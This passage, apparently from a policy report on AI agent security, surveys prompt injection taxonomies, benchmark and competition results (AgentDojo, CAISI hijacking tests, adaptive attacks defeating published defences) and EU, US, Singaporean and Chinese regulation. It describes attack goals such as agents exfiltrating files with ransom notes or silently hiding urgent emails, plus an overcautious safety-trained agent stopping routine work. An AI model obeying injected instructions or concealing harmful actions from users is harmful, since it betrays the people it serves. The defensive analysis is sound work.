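Under this scheme, an analyst could count every case that began with an injection and still record the resulting harm. The analyst must still make some choices, because each run gets only one main label per dimension. The attack on the coding assistant Cline, for example, combined an injected bug report with several other flaws in how its developers released updates.

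The scheme needed an update within the same year. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three dimensions but adds labels for two products, OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The new OpenClaw labels include contaminated session data and ways to bypass an approval step. The Codex labels include hostile instructions in a code repository and destructive changes to a project. The paper also redefines some existing labels. For instance, the label for failing to check a tool's output now covers failing to check test results and build logs when the agent writes code.

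Specific risks change too quickly for any fixed list of labels to keep up. One solution is to add 500 recorded runs for each new product to the original 1,000. Results can still be compared by source of risk, type of failure and type of harm. The labels made for OpenClaw and Codex may go out of date, as the plug-in category did, but they could be replaced without changing the rest of the scheme.

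Two other widely used classifications also have stable top-level categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on AI, in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Both editions group attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, such as disrupting the system or extracting private data, and the revision added a section on agents. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage of an attack. MITRE updates ATLAS more often than NIST updates its taxonomy, and added a group of agent techniques in October 2025.

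Frequent updates make ATLAS more current, but two audits that cite it may have used different versions. OWASP dealt with this in 2026 by stating which versions it used. Invicti describes a single appendix that links the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS. The links will stay accurate for those versions, but they can't cover techniques that MITRE adds later.

### New risks or one old flaw

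Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list, which seems to support the view that most AI security risks are one old flaw appearing in new places. The wording of the first edition, from 2023, is better evidence than the rankings. OWASP already stated there that models do not separate instructions from outside data, that no prevention inside the model was foolproof, and that injected text could turn a model into a confused deputy.

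The same document described a web page that makes a model put the user's conversation into an image's address, much as EchoLeak did with company data in 2025. In another of its examples, an attacker uses an email to take over an assistant with access to a mailbox. OWASP published this version about two weeks before Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale, so anyone designing such an assistant could have read about the danger by then.

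The main advice has not changed much either. In 2023 OWASP told developers to limit the model's access, have a person approve sensitive actions and treat the model as an untrusted user. In 2026 it recommends designing the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed like SQL injection, a problem developers could largely avoid with enough care, though OWASP was more pessimistic in its 2023 document.

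Prompt injection's first place in every edition is weaker evidence than it appears. OWASP based the ranking entirely on votes in the first two editions and mostly on a vote in the third. When OWASP had separate data, prompt injection did not rank first in it. The votes can show that practitioners have worried about prompt injection for three years, but not that it causes most of the harm.

Many failures do not involve prompt injection. Nearly half of the cases of real harm in Kumar and colleagues' registry involved no adversary. Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data, it could still delete the wrong folder, and a connector could still run an unchecked command. The flaws in connector software are also old, but they differ from prompt injection and need different repairs.

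OWASP's claim that agents bring a different class of threats also goes too far. Its announcement of the agent list highlights behaviour hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, which closely resemble Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency. Agents mainly change how far an attack can spread and how long it can last.

The old-flaw view therefore helps most with choosing defences and least with deciding what to test. For example, an assistant that gains a connector to customer complaints needs limits on its permissions both before and after the change, but testers will find the eight new attack paths only if they list its inputs and actions again.

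## Why a passed security test does not stay valid

The result of a security test can go out of date in two ways. Attackers find new methods, so a product can become easier to break even if nobody changes it. Developers also change the product, so a customer may be running a system that the testers never saw. Either change is enough to require another test.

### The same agent against new attacks

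AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich, measures how well agents resist indirect prompt injection. It simulates four settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), each with its own tools. In every test case, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

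In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo to show how much a result depends on the choice of attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models on AgentDojo and resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

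CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so a high score could not come from fitting an attack to particular test cases. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a particular application.

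### One attempt or twenty-five

A model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. CAISI measured this by trying to make an agent carry out five tasks for an attacker. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, another was downloading and running a malicious program, and the most elaborate was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

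If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25:

$$1 - (1 - 0.57)^{25} \approx 100\%.$$

The measured figure was only 80%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. For example, if four tasks each succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. These are not CAISI's figures, but they show how one average can combine tasks that an attacker will almost certainly achieve with tasks that hardly ever work.

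The difference matters because some tasks do much more harm than others. CAISI found that attacks often succeeded in running the malicious program, which could let an attacker take over the computer. Large-scale theft of files succeeded less often but would still be serious. A company that saw only the 57% average would not know which to fix first.

### Defences that worked only against known attacks

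Researchers who propose a defence often test it with a published set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes attacks, scores how well each one worked and revises the most promising. In one version, a language model rewrites the attacks between rounds. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

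Two of the defences only change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that try to detect injections let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

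Real attackers may succeed less often, because Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power and gave their automated search each filter's confidence that a text was hostile. They also warn against comparing success rates across defences, because the tests differed. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together broke every one.

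He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks more directly in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They ran fixed attacks and six kinds of adaptive attack on AgentDojo, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The next table gives the averages over all the attacks, including those on the team's own defence, RETA.

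| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 3.3% | 33.8% |
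| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | Trains the model to check each action against the user's request | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard scored best against fixed attacks and worst against adaptive ones. A company choosing between them on the fixed-attack results could therefore have picked the one easiest for an adaptive attacker to beat.

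The two columns cover different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so they ran these on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Choosing vulnerable cases probably raises the adaptive figures, but it can't explain much of PIGuard's tenfold increase, because the undefended model scored about the same in both columns.

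According to He and colleagues, filters and most training methods rely on recognising text that resembles known injections, so an attacker can get past them by keeping the same goal and changing the wording. Training on more attacks helps only partly. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on examples from an automated attacker, the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had mostly produced variations on two templates, so the model learned to recognise those templates.

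RETA is designed to avoid this by checking the agent's next action instead of the wording of the outside text. Its results are promising, but its developers produced them, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their own papers. Attacks described as "adaptive" also vary widely in effort. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 12.5% of the time on average here, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached with a single well-chosen attack, though the two teams also used different cases.

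### A public competition with 13 models

Competitions bring in more attackers than a single laboratory can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models from nine companies. The models, all from 2025, faced 41 scenarios: 18 with tools such as email and home automation, 15 in coding and 8 in which the agent operated a computer through its screen.

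An attack usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action without its final answer revealing that anything had gone wrong. For example, an agent sorting email might mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a test of scientific reasoning, but attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts involving tool use, 3.13% involving computer use and 2.51% involving coding.

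Low percentages can be misleading here too. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or some 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance, attackers would have beaten it at least once in about 80% of the scenarios:

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{324} \approx 80\%.$$

They actually did so in 13 of the 37, or 35%. The attempts weren't spread evenly, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios. A product built around one of those scenarios could be much less secure than the 0.5% figure implies.

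Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. However, the rates are averages over all attempts, including early experiments and attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker could exceed the average even with less information.

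### Which attacks work on other models

After the competition, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes from the data that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

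This makes the origin of a test set important. The organisers published only 95 of the successful attacks, all made against Qwen, and chose ones that had not worked on any closed-source model. This keeps dangerous material from the public. But a company that ran those 95 attacks on the closed models from the competition would probably see a success rate near zero, only because of how the organisers chose the attacks.

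Some attacks needed very little adaptation. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from the same participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Other attacks were hard to repeat even on a model where they had already succeeded. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that an attack won't work, though a single success is enough to show that it can.

### The same model in a different application

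Across the competition, attacks succeeded more often in the tool scenarios than in those with computer use. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.9% of the time with tools and 16.2% with computer use, and the rates for Opus 4.5 were 0.6% and 1.1%. Someone who had tested either model only with tools would have underestimated the risk of letting it operate a computer.

Even tests that all use agents with tools can disagree. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran two open models without any defence on three sets of fixed attacks. One is InjecAgent, the 1,054 cases that Kumar and colleagues compared with their incident registry. Another is AgentDyn, which has longer tasks where outside text may also contain instructions the agent needs to follow.

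| Test | Gemma-4-12B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (basic version) | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| AgentDojo | 39.5% | 11.7% |
| AgentDyn | 53.4% | 17.6% |

Gemma looks far safer than Nemotron on InjecAgent but far less safe on the other two tests. This may be partly because Nemotron is less capable. It completed only 48.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% for Gemma, and a model that often fails at the user's task may also fail at the attacker's.

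Similarly, safety training on simple exchanges does not always carry over fully when the model is used in an agent. SecAlign++ trains a model to prefer the user's instruction to one hidden in the accompanying text, using examples without tool calls. When Dhouib and colleagues tested it on agents, it worked well on Gemma, where the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.1%. It worked less well on Nemotron, where the rate on AgentDyn fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

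The training also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDyn tasks that Gemma completed from 61.7% to 45.6%. Models trained this way can become overcautious about anything a tool returns. In one example, the user asked an agent to change a password from start to finish. The original model found the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code.

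More training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Training Nemotron for twice as long cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 4.0% to 0.7%, but its score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Someone who tested only its resistance to attack would have judged the longer-trained version to be better.

### Changes that call for a new test

A change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or data can make an earlier test result inaccurate:

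| What changes | Example | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro | The competition's stored attacks worked 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one |
| Prompt | A developer adds Spotlighting to Gemma | The success rate on AgentDojo rose from 39.5% to 43.9%, although Spotlighting is meant as a defence |
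| Tool | CAISI gave its AgentDojo agent a command line | An attacker could now try to run a program on the user's computer |
| Permission | An assistant that drafts emails may now send them | A bad draft can reach someone before the user sees it |
| Data | An assistant starts reading customer complaints | Anyone who can submit a complaint can now write to its input |

Some changes make a product safer, as the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro seems to have done. But the improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the stored attacks came from people trying to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro. A fair comparison would let attackers work on the new model as well.

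Even changing a setting can affect a model's security. The same stored attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering and 35% of the time when it did not. A company that turns off reasoning to save money may therefore also be changing its security.

Not every change requires a completely new test. If a developer removes a tool or narrows a permission, the earlier result will usually overstate the risk. But a customer may not learn of a change until after it has been made, as with Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak.

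### What the makers of agents disclose

Customers could judge a test result more easily if makers published what they had tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The agents were 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks.

The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card, a document describing a system's risks and tests, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Makers published capability test results more often, for nine of the agents.

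The index measures disclosure, so some of these companies may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A customer who relies on public information is still in a weak position, because a test of the model alone leaves out most of the changes in the table above.

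Responsibility for testing can be hard to assign. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, a product for automating business tasks, runs on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot's business customers set up their own agents and decide whether actions need approval. An outside company has tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but HubSpot has not published the method or results, and the testers could not have covered every agent that a customer might build. Nine of the 30 products also let users switch between models from different suppliers in a settings menu, and changing the model is one of the most important changes to a product.

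### What fixed tests are still good for

Fixed tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same attacks after every update to check whether an old weakness has come back. An attack that works gives the developer a definite problem to fix, but if none works, the developer has ruled out only those attacks, and only for the number of attempts made. Fixed tests can also show whether a filter stops common attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that such a filter is useful even if an expert could get past it.

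A defence can also make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a newer version of the PromptGuard filter reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 42.9% of the attacked cases, down from 64.0%, because the filter deletes the whole result of a tool call if it finds anything suspicious. An attacker could therefore stop the agent from reading a document by planting an obvious injection in it.

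A set of attacks becomes less useful once none of them works, which is why Anthropic retired its original browser test. Until then, the main danger is claiming too much from the results. Dhouib and colleagues report that their training method cut the attack success rate on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, but they claim this robustness only against fixed attacks. They also tried an automated adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence it never had a success to learn from. That could mean the agents were secure or the attack was too weak.

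## Why law and official guidance lag behind

A legislature can't rewrite a law after every software update, the way a tester can rerun a set of attacks. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the rules that govern it. In a 2011 book on the subject, he gave two causes. Legislators write many laws as if the technology will stay roughly the same, and the institutions that could revise those laws work slowly.

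A law may fit a new product well but have no effect yet because its duties don't start for two years. Another may already be in force but sort products by a feature that has little to do with their security. The EU's AI Act has some of both problems.

### How the AI Act sorts products

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, while some other systems only have to meet transparency rules and the rest have few duties or none.

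A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its use appears on a list in the Act's Annex III. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. Four further terms decide who owes what:

- Intended purpose: the use that the maker describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.
- Provider: the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.
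- Deployer: the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority.
- Substantial modification: a change after sale that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the purpose.

### An agent that gains a tool after sale

AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, gives the example of a company that sells an agent for summarising internal documents. An employer buys the agent, later connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. AAIF points out that this different use can change the agent's classification, even though the model is the same.

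Whether the agent is high-risk depends first on what the seller said it was for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the agent's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the seller's material presents it as useful for almost any office task and does not consistently exclude those uses. The agent would then have been high-risk from the day of sale. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not change this if the seller's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

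If the seller instead clearly limited the agent to summaries, the employer changes the agent's purpose by asking it to rank applicants, and becomes the provider under Article 25. The employer then takes on a provider's duties for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The employer probably knows little about how the agent works, so it needs the seller's help. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU amended Article 25 in June 2026 to require the seller, as the original provider, to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the seller clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. The same restrictions that make the employer the provider can therefore also release the seller from helping.

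Substantial modification matters once a system is high-risk. Suppose the employer now has a properly assessed recruitment agent with a documented list of tools. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the agent's choice among those tools is not a modification, as long as the provider foresaw and tested it. By the same reasoning, adding a tool that emails rejections to applicants could be a modification, because nobody had assessed that action.

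The next table applies these rules to four changes. The second column is an interpretation, because neither the courts nor the final guidelines have settled such cases.

| Change | Likely result under the Act | Effect on the attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| The employer connects the summariser to customer complaints | No change of risk class | Anyone who submits a complaint can write to the agent's input |
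| The employer connects it to hiring records and has it rank applicants | High-risk, and the employer may become the provider | Applicants can write to its input through their CVs |
| A recruitment agent uses a tool from its assessed list | No substantial modification | None beyond what the provider assessed |
| Someone gives the recruitment agent an unassessed email tool | Possibly a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment | An injected instruction can now send messages |

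Connecting the hypothetical assistant described earlier to the complaints added as many as eight attack paths but did not change its risk class under the Act. The class depends on what people use a system for and whom it could harm, while exposure to prompt injection depends on the system's inputs, data and permitted actions. Nannini and colleagues make the related point that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes may share the same architecture, but the first has to meet the full high-risk requirements and the second only transparency rules.

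That choice is reasonable for a law concerned with unfair hiring decisions, but it makes the risk class a poor guide to security. An agent with access to a company's entire mailbox can fall outside the high-risk rules, while a well-isolated CV-sorting program is subject to them.

The Act also assumes that the seller or the employer makes each change. If the operator of a remote MCP server alters what a tool does without changing its description, neither of them has modified anything, and both may be unaware of the change. The employer's assessment would then describe what the tool used to do.

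### What the critics get right

Osmond and Jego (2026) make the broadest criticism in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that because an agent works out its steps as it goes, its developer can't foresee them and a fixed "intended purpose" makes little sense. They also argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a deployer takes an open model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database.

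The first argument goes too far. A developer may not be able to predict the order of an agent's tool calls but can still know which tools it has. Osmond and Jego rely on this when they criticise the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, for worrying that an agent's purposes may be too wide. They argue that the system prompt and the available tools strictly limit an agent. This is largely true of the tools, but prompt injection is possible because a system prompt does not reliably limit what an agent does.

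Their second argument leaves out part of Article 25, which covers a deployer who turns a system to a high-risk use. The argument is stronger when the new use is not on the high-risk list. Someone who connects an agent to a live database for stock control may make the agent far more dangerous without becoming the provider of a high-risk system.

Gardhouse and colleagues focus on what the Act requires of high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare how it measured this. That works for image recognition, where a tester can compare the program's answers with the correct ones, but many agent tasks have no single correct answer.

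Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's. An accuracy figure declared from the results at Anthropic would have been little help in predicting the results at the Journal. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, but an agent that handles applications for benefits could have the same problem.

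Nannini and colleagues make the most specific criticism. They accept that the Act covers agents but ask how anyone would notice a substantial modification. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, a software update makes a product legally new if it changes the original functions in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the changed product.

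This test suits a software patch with a release date, but it is much harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour shifts over months as it accumulates memories, because there may be no single change or new release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They presented this as current law in April 2026. Two months later, the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so for most such agents the conclusion is now a prediction about the law in December 2027.

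### The case that the Act already covers agents

Legislators did not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, since a broad definition of an AI system does not need amending each time a new architecture appears. They find that an agent meets every part of that definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval before each step and one that never does, and sending an email counts as influencing a virtual environment.

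The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". Anyone who sells an agent therefore has to comply with the Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, and may need to build in safeguards.

The Act also regulates the general-purpose models on which most agents run. It places extra duties on the most capable ones, which could pose "systemic risk" under the Act, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can affect whether those duties apply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls for developers to test them with tools and surrounding software, not just with single questions. This is an advantage over a law written only for chatbots.

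It still leaves a gap between the model and the finished product. A model developer can't test every set of tools that customers will connect, and most rules for the finished product apply only if its use is high-risk. The Act's broad definition determines whether the law covers an agent, but not whether anyone has to secure a new connector.

### From proposal to duties

The Act's main dates are:

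- April 2021: the Commission proposed the Act, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT.
- August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- February 2025: the first eight bans took effect.
- July 2025: the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models.
- November 2025: the Commission proposed to amend the Act.
- May 2026: the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.
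- June 2026: the European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments, which postponed the high-risk duties.
- August 2026: transparency duties began, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect.
- December 2027: high-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment.
- August 2028: high-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products.

The duties covering an agent that ranks job applicants will apply 80 months after the law was proposed. Negotiation took the first 40 months, and the other 40 are a transition period, which the 2026 delay lengthened by 16. Without that delay, the wait would still have been 64 months.

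The European Commission justified its amendments by pointing to implementation problems that companies and others had raised during 2025. One likely problem was the lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards would turn broad phrases such as "appropriate level of cybersecurity" into specific tasks.

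In early 2026, the standard for quality management had completed its public consultation, but those for risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still working drafts. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and had shortened their procedure for the most delayed drafts. More than 1,000 experts contribute to the work, and the risk-management draft alone had received over 400 requests for reconsideration.

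Slow drafting can also make a standard outdated before anyone uses it. OWASP published its agent list in December 2025, after the drafting round for the cybersecurity standard, and the January 2026 drafts did not reflect it. The drafters could still add it, but that would take more time.

Guidance has also been late. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* notes that the Commission was due to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. The draft appeared on 19 May. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* dates the guidelines on transparency to 20 July, 13 days before the transparency duties began. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the guidelines reached the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, more than three months after those duties began.

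There is still very little official guidance on agents. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported in May that the Commission had updated its published answers to say that the Act covers agents. In the same answer, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which should explain when a customer who changes an agent becomes its provider. That question is the main uncertainty in the recruitment example, yet companies have been selling agents of this kind since 2024.

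Staffing may slow enforcement too. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that size could examine a handful of models closely, but not the applications that other companies build on them.

Older products may stay outside the Act for longer. According to the draft guidelines, Article 111 applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before the cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. For other older systems, whether adding a new tool counts as a significant design change could determine whether the high-risk rules apply.

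### NIST's work on agents

US guidance on AI agent security has also lagged. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and NIST writes voluntary guidance, which should be faster to produce than law. Yet CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January 2026, a year after CAISI's tests had shown how easily attackers could hijack an agent. Replies were due by 9 March.

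The request covers risks from hostile data, such as indirect prompt injection, from models with deliberately planted backdoors, and from models that do harm without any attacker. NIST also asked how a protection's effectiveness varies when developers change the model, its tools or the surrounding software, and how updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software.

NIST also asked for information about systems whose actions have lasting effects outside the system itself, and generally not about chatbots or retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. This boundary can be awkward, as EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows. Nobody had asked Copilot to act autonomously, so a reply about this kind of product could have been out of scope, although its security problem was much the same as an agent's.

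In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out plans to support industry-led standards, help developers agree on open protocols, and fund research on subjects such as how an agent proves its identity. At that stage, the programme consisted mostly of consultations, including a request for comments by 2 April on a paper about agent identity.

CAISI summarised the replies in report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in spring 2026. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents. They also agreed that basic cybersecurity practice still applies but needs adapting, and many asked the government for practical guidance. The report summarises these views but does not provide that guidance.

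The US guidance on "control incidents" followed on 16 October 2026, nine months after the request for information and about two years after Anthropic let the public try an agent that operates a computer. NIST's process was faster than the EU's, but even voluntary guidance needs rounds of comment if companies are to accept it.

### Singapore and China

Singapore acted earlier than either. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agents on 22 January 2026, two weeks after NIST asked its questions. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's possible harm before deployment, make named people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls throughout its life and give users enough information to use it responsibly.

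The framework is voluntary and is meant to be revised as practice develops. A small government can publish such a document quickly, partly because it creates no new offences and needs no parliamentary vote. Companies can ignore it, but it may still have some force in practice, since a customer can write its recommendations into a contract.

China has used both warnings and binding rules. On 5 February 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured installations of OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet and to strengthen access controls. The warning came about three months after OpenClaw's release and within days of the first reports of malicious skills. Officials can warn about one product this quickly because they don't have to define a whole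 category of technology.

China has shown that binding AI rules can be made in months. The government published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. The EU took ten times as long to get from its proposal to the AI Act's entry into force. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because Chinese agencies can issue such measures without the negotiations between governments and an elected parliament that an EU law requires. The Chinese measures cover services that generate text, images and other content for the public, so they fit a chatbot better than an agent that changes files on a company's server.

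### Why acting earlier can also go wrong

Even a faster process would face what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

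A law written for one form of AI application can become obsolete when that form is replaced. Suppose a legislature had responded to the May 2023 attacks on ChatGPT plug-ins by requiring every plug-in store to review each add-on's code. OpenAI withdrew plug-ins the following year, and MCP replaced the single store with servers that anyone can publish anywhere, so the law would have had nothing obvious to apply to. OWASP dropped its plug-in category after one edition, but a statute is much harder to withdraw than an entry on a list.

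MCP illustrates how security requirements become harder to impose once a technology is widely used. In November 2024, Anthropic could easily have made authentication compulsory for every remote server, because hardly any existed. By 2026, thousands of servers were running without authentication, and changing the specification could not add it to them.

The AI Act benefited from its slow passage. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them late in the negotiations. If the Act had passed in 2022, it would have gone into force without them, just as ChatGPT was making such models the basis of most new AI products.

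Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct. The AI Act has some of this flexibility. According to the draft guidelines, the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add or remove entries without a completely new law, so it could add a new kind of use fairly quickly. But it could not use this power to make the Act classify products by attack surface, because the list is organised by use.

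Standards can also fix a choice too early. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of the replies to NIST, gives agent identity as an example. Several companies each want NIST to adopt their own method for proving which agent is acting and on whose behalf, and the method it chooses could become the one everyone else has to support. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers start to treat them as the normal level of care.

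### How much general law already covers

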